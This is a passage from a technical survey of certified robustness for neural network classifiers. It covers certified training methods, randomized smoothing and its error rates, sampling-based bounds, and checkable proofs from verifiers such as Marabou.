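Training with CROWN's bounds usually produces worse networks than training with interval bounds, even though CROWN's bounds are tighter. De Palma attributes this to the relative smoothness of interval bounds. Tighter relaxations can jump as the weights change, which makes good weights harder to find.

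### Mixing in attacks and learning from robust teachers

Training on interval bounds alone simplifies networks too much, so recent methods mix the upper and lower estimates. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

(1 − α) × (loss on the attacked input) + α × (loss from the interval bound).

In CIFAR-10 experiments with this loss, De Palma used α = 0.004 at radius 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255, so a tiny share of the interval loss is enough to make a network certifiable at the smaller radius. Another method, SABR, computes intervals only for a small box around the attacked input. Both losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't certify the network. A verifier with sound bounds does that after training, usually using branch and bound.

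De Palma adds a teacher network trained only with adversarial training, which makes it accurate and hard to attack but almost impossible to certify. He then trains a student network with the same architecture on a mixed loss, with an extra term that keeps its last hidden layer close to the teacher's. Over six runs at 2/255, this raised ordinary accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8/255, ordinary accuracy rose by about one point, and certified accuracy did not clearly change.

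Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use the teacher differently. Their method, AD-CERT, trains the student to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original, and a separate interval loss keeps the student certifiable. The next table comes from their comparison on CIFAR-10, again with ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy in each cell. SortNet is a 1-Lipschitz network built for the ℓ∞ norm, and the others are ReLU networks.

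| Method | ℓ∞ radius 2/255 | ℓ∞ radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds alone | 67.5% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% |
| SortNet | 67.7% / 56.9% | 54.8% / 40.4% |
| Mixed loss (MTL-IBP) | 78.8% / 64.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% |
| De Palma's teacher method | 81.6% / 64.6% | 55.1% / 35.5% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% |

At 2/255, the standard-width network that Ladner and colleagues tested does slightly better than all of these on both measures, with a certified accuracy of 66.0%.

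Differences of a point or less between methods mean little. When Melis and colleagues re-ran De Palma's method with their own teacher and settings, it certified 59.8% at 2/255 instead of 64.6%. They acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) examine how much of the field's progress comes from tuning. They gave four methods the same automated search, with 300 trials per benchmark, and compared each method's best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. At 2/255, the older method CROWN-IBP gained nearly six points of ordinary accuracy over the best published result. At 8/255, plain interval training, which dates from 2018, was still among the best methods for higher ordinary accuracy. They conclude that progress at this radius has stalled.

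They also object to the common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test set. When they instead chose settings using a held-out fifth of the training images, every method's trade-offs on the CIFAR-10 test set became worse. Each certificate in the published counts is still valid, but the percentages probably overstate how the methods would do on new images.

### Why certification costs accuracy

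De Palma's teacher network for radius 8/255 classifies 78.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while its student classifies only 55.1% correctly. At radius 2/255, the difference is less than seven percentage points. Researchers disagree about what causes this loss of accuracy.

One explanation is that loose bounds force training to simplify a network until its interval bounds are tight, as in the example that lost its dependence on x₁. The results for the teachers and students fit this explanation well. They share an architecture, a dataset and a radius, but the teacher is more accurate on both ordinary and attacked images. At 8/255, it classifies 41.6% of images correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 36.8% for the student. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the verifier certified none of the 500 images it tried on this teacher, and AutoAttack may have missed counterexamples.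 The mixed losses provide stronger evidence. At 2/255, MTL-IBP raised ordinary accuracy by 11 points and certified accuracy by eight compared with interval training. If changing the loss can improve accuracy that much, the data cannot have been what limited the earlier networks.

Loose bounds are mostly a problem during training. For the AD-CERT network at 8/255, 36.7% of test images remain correctly classified under AutoAttack and the verifier certifies 35.8%, so a perfect verifier could add at most about one percentage point. Tightening the training bounds is not enough, because training with tighter bounds has produced worse networks. It is difficult to find bounds that are both tight and easy to optimise.

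Another explanation is that these networks lack the capacity to represent a function that is both accurate and certifiable. The type of network matters. At 8/255, SortNet certifies 4.6 points more than the best ReLU network in the table, although at 2/255 it is eight points behind. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at the larger radius. Size matters too, at least for Lipschitz networks. When Hu and colleagues made LipNeXt four times as wide, its ordinary accuracy on 400 ImageNet classes rose from 40.5% to 51.7%, and its certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%.

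On CIFAR-10, however, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised ordinary accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset. When they added artificially generated images, doubling the size to 512 million parameters improved every figure and brought ordinary accuracy to 92.7%, so the model had been limited more by a lack of data than by its capacity. Theory doesn't point to a general barrier either. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that suitable 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, though the question is open for several outputs.

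Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, attribute the limit on certified robust accuracy to the data instead. Some images are ambiguous, such as a photograph that looks like a cat but could show the back of a dog. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on such data. It is the average of 1 − max p(k | x), where p(k | x) is the probability that an input x belongs to class k. Zhang and Sun argue that requiring robustness has the same effect as blurring the data over the region around each input. The blurred classes overlap more, so the Bayes error rises.

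A one-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose class A is spread evenly between 0 and 1, class B is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and both are equally common. A classifier that switches from A to B at 1 makes no errors. But at a radius of 0.1, it can't be certified on inputs between 0.9 and 1.1, which are 10% of the data, because its decision changes within that radius. No other classifier does better, so certified accuracy cannot exceed 90%. If class B began at 1.2 instead, a classifier that switched at 1.1 could reach 100% certified accuracy. The limit therefore depends on how close the classes are.

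For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun calculate an upper limit of 67.49% on certified accuracy, compared with a best result of 62.84% in 2023. The comparison must concern a small radius such as 2/255, because results at 8/255 are far lower. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) extends the argument to a weaker requirement, that the decision hold for most of the region instead of all of it. The Bayes error also limits accuracy under this requirement, but only through a much smaller neighbourhood.

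Overlap between classes sets a limit in principle, but it explains little of the loss of accuracy measured so far. The overlap is the same for a teacher and its student, so it cannot account for the student's lower scores on both ordinary and attacked images. The CIFAR-10 images themselves also show no overlap at a radius of 2/255. Yang and colleagues found that even the closest training images of different classes are more than 13 times as far apart as that radius requires. Zhang and Sun's limit applies to the wider distribution from which the images were drawn. Nobody knows that distribution exactly, so their figure of 67.49% depends on an estimate of it.

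The estimate is also hard to reconcile with attack results. De Palma's teacher for 2/255 classifies 73.3% of test images correctly under AutoAttack. If the true ceiling at that radius is 67.49%, AutoAttack must have missed counterexamples for nearly 6% of test images. That is possible, since the verifier could certify hardly any of this network's decisions. Certified accuracy would be a more decisive test, because a sound result clearly above the ceiling at the same radius would refute the estimate. The best certified accuracy so far is 66.0%, 1.5 points below the estimated ceiling.

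## Certificates with a stated chance of error

Randomized smoothing produces certificates by running a network on many noisy copies of an input and counting its answers. It only needs to query the network, so it works on networks too large for bound propagation and on networks whose weights are secret. But each certificate has a small, stated chance of being wrong, and it applies to a new classifier built from the network, not to the network itself.

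### Voting under noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed the now-standard version of randomized smoothing in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method takes any base classifier f and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input x. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to output under this noise.

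Let p be the probability of that class. If p is above one half, g gives the same answer everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

from x. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. If no other class has a probability above q, a more general formula gives the radius (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which can be positive even when p is below one half.

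To see why the formula holds, call the winning class A and suppose the input moves by δ. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Since f could be any function, the proof has to allow for the worst possible set of inputs that f assigns to A. This set has probability p under the old cloud and as little as possible under the new one, so it consists of the points where the old cloud is densest relative to the new. At a point z, the ratio of the two densities is

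exp((‖δ‖² − 2δ·(z − x)) / 2σ²),

which depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst set is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For the set to have probability p, the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, the probability of A is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With two classes, a classifier with exactly this boundary is possible, so nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

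The small network with the margin h₁ − h₂ − 0.75 outputs A wherever x₂ > 0.375 and x₁ + x₂ > 0.75. With σ = 0.5, it outputs A on 88.1% of the noisy copies of (1, 1), so the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of about 0.59 there. The network's own ℓ2 safe radius at that point is 0.625, but the two radii describe different classifiers. At (0.4, 0.4), for example, the network outputs A, but it does so on only 40% of the noisy copies, so the smoothed classifier outputs B.

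### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on a few noisy copies, typically 100, and pick the most common class.
2. Run f on n fresh copies, typically 100,000, and count the votes for that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on p. The chance that this bound exceeds the true p is at most α, typically 0.001.
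4. If the bound is above one half, put it into the formula and return the class and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The copies in step 2 have to be fresh because the class won in step 1 partly by luck, and counting the same votes again would overstate p.

The number of samples limits the radius. If all n copies agree, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n), because a class with a smaller p would win n votes in a row with a probability below α. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. The procedure can't certify a larger radius with these settings, even if f outputs the same class everywhere. The radius grows slowly with n. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 samples that all agree, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

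Each certificate therefore takes about 100,000 forward passes. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image, or about 15 hours for their 500 test images. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, put the typical requirement at 10,000 to 100,000 passes. Getting a prediction from g without a certificate takes far fewer passes. With 100 passes, Cohen and colleagues got an ImageNet prediction in 0.15 seconds, though the procedure abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 passes, it abstained on 1%.

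One way to save samples is to stop early when the result is clear. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow this, because each extra check of the votes adds another chance of error. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) instead uses confidence sequences, which are valid at all sample sizes simultaneously.

Lin and colleagues avoid the noisy passes. They approximate the network by a linear function around the input, derive an approximate distribution of its class probabilities, and sample from that distribution. This was up to 494 times as fast as the noisy passes on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. They justify the method theoretically, but their confidence interval covers only the error from sampling the approximate distribution, so more samples will not correct the radius if the approximation overstates p.

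### What the error rate means

The error rate α is the chance, over the random noise drawn during certification, that the procedure returns too large a radius. It is not the share of perturbations that change g's decision, which is zero inside the ball when the certificate is correct.

Errors accumulate over many inputs. With 1,000 certificates at α = 0.001, up to one wrong certificate is expected, and the chance of at least one can reach 63%. Keeping the total chance of error at 0.001 requires an α of one in a million for each input. With 100,000 samples, this smaller α lowers the largest possible radius from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

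Hu and colleagues argue that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that reducing it takes many more samples. The increase is moderate, at least when the votes are unanimous. The number of samples needed for a given bound then grows with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the error rate. Reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore only doubles the number of samples, although no number of samples can bring α to zero.

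A vote count is also a weak witness, because someone could repeat the sampling until a lucky run produced a large radius, and readers couldn't tell this from the reported count. Anyone who can query the network can repeat the sampling with their own noise, but that takes as much computation as the original certification.

Using the certificate means replacing the network with its smoothed version. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) notes that this rules out smoothing where the output must match the original model's, as in physics simulations. In practice, people run an estimate of the smoothed classifier based on a limited number of votes. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can choose a perturbation just inside the certified radius that makes the vote nearly even, so the prediction procedure often abstains.

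The formula also fails if a system discards some of the noisy copies, such as those on which the network is unsure, and counts votes only among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that the decision can then change inside the resulting ball. Suppose a filter discards nine copies in ten, and A wins 90% of the remaining votes. Putting 0.9 into the formula gives a radius of 1.28σ. But the share of copies that pass the filter can change as the input moves, so the proof applies only to shares of all the copies. Of all the copies, 9% pass and yield A, and 1% pass and yield a rival. The general formula with p = 0.09 and q = 0.01 gives a radius of only 0.49σ. This correction needs no extra model evaluations. Khilji and colleagues also found actual cases where a published filter's decision changed inside the radius computed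 from the remaining votes.

### ImageNet at radius 1

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier is still accurate under heavy noise. Noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 194 over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image, compared with a certified radius of about 1. Networks trained only on clean images do badly under such noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images.

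Later work puts a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The two together count as the base classifier, so the theorem still applies, and the classifier's weights can remain secret. The denoiser is usually a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to predict the noise in an image. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) point out that any error in this prediction remains in the image, multiplied by σ. They train the classifier on images where these errors are especially harmful.

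The table compares several smoothed classifiers with LipNeXt. The result for an unmodified pretrained classifier comes from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025).

| Classifier | Type of certificate | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images (2019) | smoothing | 57% | 37% |
| Denoiser and pretrained classifier | smoothing | 74.4% | 52.4% |
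| Denoiser and classifier trained on denoised images | smoothing | 76% | 59% |
| Denoiser and classifier trained on harmful errors | smoothing | 79% | 64% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | deterministic | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so their lead of 64% over 59% is a difference of five images. A 95% confidence interval for the 64% runs from about 54% to 73%, and even the lower end is more than twice LipNeXt's figure. Smoothing also certifies more images than LipNeXt at small radii. Sun and colleagues' pretrained classifier certifies 64.4% of images at radius 0.5, so it certifies at least as many at the smaller radius of 36/255, where LipNeXt certifies 41.2%.

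These smoothed classifiers benefit from large pretrained models and can have any architecture, but each certificate takes 10,000 passes through both the denoiser and the classifier. LipNeXt needs a single pass, and its certificates have no sampling error.

The choice of σ involves a trade-off, as Sun and colleagues' results on ImageNet show:

| Noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
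| σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| σ chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The drop to zero in the top row comes from the sample limit, since 10,000 unanimous votes certify at most 3.2σ, or 1.6.

Choosing σ separately for each image needs care, because the proof assumes the same noise distribution around the original image and the perturbed one. Sun and colleagues choose σ with another smoothed classifier and certify that the choice stays the same within some radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two error rates add up. They checked their theorems with the proof assistant Lean, but this does not verify any particular sampling run. Their classifier gives useful certificates at every radius in the table, but a fixed σ does better at each one.

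### Why ℓ∞ regions are harder

An ℓ2 ball of radius r contains an ℓ∞ box of radius r/√d, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, this is about r/55. Hedayatnia and colleagues list a smoothed classifier, SmoothAdv, that certifies 63.4% of CIFAR-10 images at ℓ2 radius 0.5. That radius covers an ℓ∞ box of radius 2.3/255, so smoothing comes close to the best deterministic result at 2/255, which is 66.0%. Covering a box of radius 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. At 1.75, the highest certified accuracy that Sun and colleagues list is 8.8%, compared with 40.4% for the deterministic SortNet at 8/255.

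Other kinds of noise do not remove this dependence on d. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers noise that is independent in each coordinate. If a classifier depends only on the sum of all coordinates, the noise in this sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, but adding ε to every coordinate shifts the sum by εd. An ε of a few times σ/√d is then enough to change the vote, so no certificate that must hold for every base classifier can have a much larger ℓ∞ radius.

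Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, prove a similar limit for every noise distribution. For a fixed ℓ∞ radius, the variance of the noise in nearly every pixel must grow in proportion to d. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the noise eventually obscures the image. They conclude that smoothing can do little better than dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d.

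The effect is weaker if d grows only because the same picture has a higher resolution. Cohen and colleagues note that larger images tolerate more noise. For example, averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ can be four times as large. The ℓ2 radius then grows by the same factor as √d, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. This doesn't help a classifier that needs the detail lost in averaging.

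The limits also assume that the certificate uses only the class probabilities under one kind of noise. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) suggests collecting more information about the base classifier. Double-sampling methods do this by counting votes under a second noise distribution, which rules out some of the worst-case classifiers. In theory this can give an ℓ∞ radius that does not shrink as d grows, according to *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024).

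### Sampling inside the region

Other methods keep the original network and draw random inputs from the region itself. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) uses sampling to tighten linear bounds. In deep networks, the computed limits on a neuron's argument can be much wider than the range of values that occur. PT-LiRPA, the paper's method, runs the network on random inputs from the region and records each neuron's lowest and highest argument. It then computes the linear bounds over these narrower ranges. Unlike smoothing, it needs the network's weights.

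The sampled ranges can miss extreme values, but a statistical result Wilks published in 1942 limits how much of the region they miss. If at least one sample lands in the part of the region where a neuron has its lowest 0.1% of values, the neuron's value falls below the sampled minimum in at most 0.1% of the region. All n samples miss that part with probability 0.999ⁿ, which is below 1% for n = 4,603. Marzari and colleagues also estimate how far the missed values can lie outside the sampled range.

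With at least 99% confidence, PT-LiRPA certified radii up to 3.31 and 2.26 times as large as those from two other probabilistic methods, one of them randomized smoothing. Its radii were also up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case verifiers. The guarantees differ in kind, so these ratios do not show that PT-LiRPA is better at proving robustness. Marzari and colleagues present it as a complement to formal verifiers, for instances those verifiers cannot settle.

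For the small network, the robustness claim is false on the box of radius 0.63 around (1, 1), but the network outputs B on only about 0.4% of the area. The statement "the network outputs A on at least 99% of the region" is therefore true, but an attacker can still pick an input from the 0.4% where it outputs B. In a region with thousands of dimensions, the harmful part can be so small that random sampling almost never finds it, while an attack that follows the network's gradients does.

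Conformal methods get a similar guarantee from ranks. If we draw 999 random points from the region, compute the margin at each, and then draw one more point the same way, each of the 1,000 points is equally likely to have the lowest margin. The new point therefore falls below the lowest of the 999 with probability at most one in a thousand. This works for any network and needs only queries. The probability is taken over the 999 points and the new one together, whereas Wilks's result separates the confidence in the sample from the share of the region that the sample misses. Both guarantees apply to randomly drawn points, not to points that an attacker chooses.

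Conformal prediction more often uses labelled examples than points from one region. It returns a set of classes that contains the correct one for, say, 95% of future inputs, if those inputs come from the same distribution as the examples. Inputs altered by an attacker break this condition, so covering them also requires a bound on how far any allowed change can move the network's scores. Smoothing or bound propagation can supply this bound.

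## Producing a proof that someone else can check

When a verifier reports that a claim is proved, the user usually gets only that verdict, and the verifier can be a very large program. In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, Komendantskaya (2025) describes a mature verifier as a complex library for several platforms and considers it close to infeasible to prove one correct directly. Verifiers do give wrong answers, and even the winner of the 2026 competition gave one.

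### Testing verifiers on questions with known answers

When a verifier wrongly reports "proved" on an ordinary benchmark, the error is exposed only if somebody finds a counterexample, which may never happen on hard instances. SoundnessBench avoids this problem by planting counterexamples. Each network is trained to misclassify a chosen input in the region being verified, and trained so that ordinary attacks fail to find that input. The verifier is not given the input, and any "proved" result for the region is an error. The benchmark has exposed bugs in established verifiers.

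The special training is needed because attacks can easily find even rare counterexamples. For example, in the small network's box of radius 0.63, random sampling often misses the few inputs that give B, but an attack that tries the corners finds one immediately.

SAT ReLU encodes logical formulas as ReLU networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. If the encoding is correct, the network has a violating input exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, so "proved" is wrong for a satisfiable formula and "refuted" is wrong for an unsatisfiable one. For example, no assignment satisfies all four of the clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b", so a correct encoding of them has no violating input.

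Such tests can reveal bugs in a verifier. But a verifier that passes them may still be wrong about the next network, so its user needs evidence for each answer.

### From search tree to proof tree

Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou, a verifier that combines linear programming with splitting. The proof is a tree with the same shape as the search. Each leaf contains evidence that the linear constraints collected along its branch contradict one another.

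That evidence is a list of multipliers. Suppose every equation in a leaf has the form "expression = 0", and every variable vᵢ has a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. Multiplying each equation by some number and adding the results gives a new equation,

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ = 0.

The left side is largest when each variable with a positive coefficient is at its upper limit and each with a negative coefficient is at its lower limit. If this largest value is negative, the left side cannot be zero, so no values satisfy all the constraints. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the constraints contradict one another. Each leaf of the proof therefore needs to store only one number per equation, however long the solver took to find the contradiction.

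The multipliers are easy to obtain because Marabou uses the simplex algorithm, which adds multiples of equations to one another, and Marabou records those multiples. It also tightens the variables' limits thousands of times during a search. For each variable, it keeps two lists of multipliers, one for the current lower limit and one for the upper, and updates them as the limits change, because storing a separate proof for each step would take too much memory.

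Some deductions depend on the ReLU function. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. No combination of the linear equations gives this result, so the proof records it as a lemma, along with the rule that justifies it and the multipliers for the bound on the output.

### The proof for the small network

We prove by contradiction that m(x) = h₁ − h₂ − 0.75 is positive on the box of radius 0.5 around (1, 1). Suppose m(x) ≤ 0 for some x in the box. Let a₁ and a₂ be the arguments of the two ReLUs, and let s = h₁ − h₂. Then s ≤ 0.75 and, since x is in the box, x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ ≥ 0.5.

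At the root of the tree is a lemma. Since a₁ = x₁ + x₂, it is at least 1, so the first neuron is active and h₁ = a₁. The tree then splits on the second neuron. This table contains the equations and the multipliers for both leaves:

| Expression that equals 0 | Multiplier if h₂ is active | Multiplier if h₂ is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ − a₁ | −1 | −1 |
| x₁ − x₂ − a₂ | 1 | 0 |
| h₁ − h₂ − s | −1 | −1 |
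| h₁ − a₁ (from the lemma) | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ − a₂ (from the split) | −1 | not in this leaf |

In the active leaf, the checker multiplies each expression by its number and adds them up. Everything cancels except

s − 2x₂ = 0.

But s is at most 0.75 and x₂ is at least 0.5, so the left side is at most 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, which contradicts the assumption.

In the inactive leaf, the sum is

s + h₂ − x₁ − x₂ = 0.

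The split sets h₂ to 0, so the left side is at most 0.75 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.25. The assumption in this case requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.75, but both coordinates are at least 0.5, so their sum is at least 1. Neither case is possible, so m is positive throughout the box.

The same proof fails at radius 0.7, where the claim is false. The lower limits of x₁ and x₂ drop to 0.3, and both sums can reach 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15. This is not negative, so the checker rejects the proof. No other multipliers would work, because the counterexample (0.3, 0.3) satisfies every constraint in both leaves. A correct checker will therefore reject any attempted proof of this claim, even if the verifier that produced it is buggy or dishonest.

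For a larger network, Isac and colleagues' checker goes through the tree in the same way:

1. It reads the original query and confirms that the root of the tree contains the same constraints.
2. At each split, it confirms that the two branches are the active and inactive cases of one ReLU in the network. Without this step, a proof could simply leave out a difficult case.
3. It updates the equations and limits along each branch, and confirms that every lemma follows from a permitted rule.
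4. At each leaf, it combines the equations with the multipliers and confirms that the largest possible value is negative.

None of these steps involves a search or a division. The tree itself can still have exponentially many leaves.

### How large the proofs get

Isac and colleagues tested their method on four properties of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou reported 113 of the 180 claims as proved, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker accepted 97 of the 113 proofs in full and rejected 77 leaves in the others. cvc5, a general-purpose SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, confirmed a contradiction in every rejected leaf, in under 20 seconds each. Marabou's verdicts were therefore right despite errors in some of its multipliers, which were probably caused by rounding.

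Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than the original search. That figure may understate the overhead, because Isac and colleagues had to switch off parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs. Marabou's preprocessing ran before proof production began, so the proofs don't cover it.

Memory is a bigger obstacle. Marabou stores every lemma it derives, and many aren't needed for the final contradiction. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that removes the unnecessary ones. Whenever the search closes a leaf, the algorithm looks up which limits the leaf's sum uses and which lemmas supplied them, then repeats this for those lemmas. It can delete lemmas that no leaf depends on.

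A second step uses the slack in each contradiction to remove unneeded lemmas. Suppose the largest possible value of a leaf's sum is −2, and a lemma lowered it by 1. Without the lemma the value is −1, which is still negative, so the lemma can be removed from that leaf. Removing the lemmas with the smallest effects first eliminates as many as possible from each leaf, though not necessarily from the whole tree.

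The table shows the average results for five of the six benchmarks. A proof's size is the number of multiplier lists it contains, counting both leaves and lemmas.

| Benchmark | ReLU neurons per network | Proof size, before → after | Checking time, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.32 s → 0.11 s |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 128 | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 s → 1.0 s |
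| Safety certificates for controllers | 65–198 | 163,592 → 51,284 | 13.8 s → 2.6 s |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66 s → 8 s |
| MNIST classifier (CORA) | 1,750 | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 s → 266 s |

Before minimisation, checking a proof for the MNIST classifier took longer on average than the 1,278 seconds needed to find it. With minimisation, checking took much less time, but the search time rose to 1,583 seconds. The checking times may not cover a complete check, because Isac and colleagues list support for checking the lemmas' own proofs as future work.

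The original version ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries, even with 16 GB. Deleting unused lemmas, without the second step, eliminated these failures and raised the number of settled queries from 123 to 151. Each query had a limit of five hours on one processor. The tools that settled every ACAS Xu instance in the 2026 competition took less than two minutes per instance, but they didn't produce proofs. The hardware and the set of queries differ, but checkable answers clearly still take far more computation.

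The MNIST classifier is also the largest network in these experiments, which include every competition benchmark that proof-producing Marabou scales to reasonably well. The competition's CIFAR100 networks are much larger, and far too large for proof-producing Marabou.

### Smaller networks and shorter proofs

Proving a claim for a simpler network can shorten the proof. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) divides such a proof into two parts. The first shows that the simpler network satisfies the claim. The second shows that the simpler network allows every output of the original, so the claim also holds for the original.

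On the box of radius 0.3 around (1, 1), for example, h₂ always lies between 0 and 0.6. A verifier can replace this neuron with an unknown number t in that range. The margin becomes x₁ + x₂ − t − 0.75, which is at least 1.4 − 0.6 − 0.75 = 0.05, so the claim holds without any split. The second part of the proof only has to show that h₂ stays in the range. At radius 0.5, t can be as high as 1 and the bound drops to −0.75, so the verifier has to restore the neuron.

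Elboher and colleagues use the verifier CORA to merge neurons and Marabou to prove the claim for the smaller network. Their algorithm determines whether the claim holds before it tries to produce a proof, so a fast verifier that cannot produce proofs can do the first step. They have not yet implemented or measured the method, so how much it shortens proofs is unknown.

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) describes a proof format that records only the tree of active and inactive neurons, without the multipliers. The checker solves the problem in each leaf itself. For the small network at radius 0.5, the entire proof would be the instruction to split on h₂. Different verifiers can produce such proofs because most of them already build this kind of tree. But the checker needs an optimisation solver, which is a much larger program to trust than one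 that adds up equations.

Fast verifiers such as α,β-CROWN don't use the simplex algorithm, but the slopes α and multipliers β that they optimise can serve as similar evidence. Every permitted value gives a sound bound, so a checker can take the verifier's final values, confirm that they are in range, and compute the bound once without repeating the optimisation.

### Proving the checker correct

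Isac and colleagues wrote their original checker in C++ with floating-point numbers. It was much simpler than Marabou, but nobody had proved it correct. In *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023) rewrote the checker in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. Imandra also calculates with exact numbers of any length, which avoids rounding.

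The main theorem the team wanted to prove was that, at each leaf, if the checker accepts a list of multipliers, then no values within the limits satisfy all the equations. The lemmas need a similar theorem. In 2023 the team had proved only supporting facts from linear algebra, but it later completed the work. Komendantskaya describes the result as the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

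The 2023 version was about 150 times slower than the C++ checker on ACAS Xu proofs, though every example finished in under 40 minutes. Part of the slowdown came from storing vectors as simple lists, which are easier to reason about than faster data structures. Desmartin and colleagues also let users skip some checks to save time, so readers need to know which checks ran.

Certifying a Lipschitz network requires no search, so the certifier is simple enough for researchers to verify the whole program. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) wrote and verified such a program in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*. They found that earlier, unverified implementations could be unsound, partly because of how those implementations computed the Lipschitz constant.

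A common method for this, power iteration, repeatedly multiplies a vector by a layer's matrix and measures how much the vector stretches. The measured stretch approaches the true constant from below. Suppose a layer doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so its constant is 2. Starting from (1, 1), the first measurement is √5/√2 ≈ 1.58. A program that stopped there would certify a radius about 26% too large. More iterations shrink the error, but the estimate can still be too low whenever the program stops.

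### TorchLean

George and colleagues go further and define the network itself inside a theorem prover. Their library, TorchLean, is built for Lean, which checks every proof with a small trusted core called the kernel. A user writes a network in a style similar to PyTorch, and TorchLean translates it into a graph of basic operations with a precise mathematical meaning. TorchLean uses the same graph to run the network, compute bounds and check certificates, so no export step can change the network between tasks.

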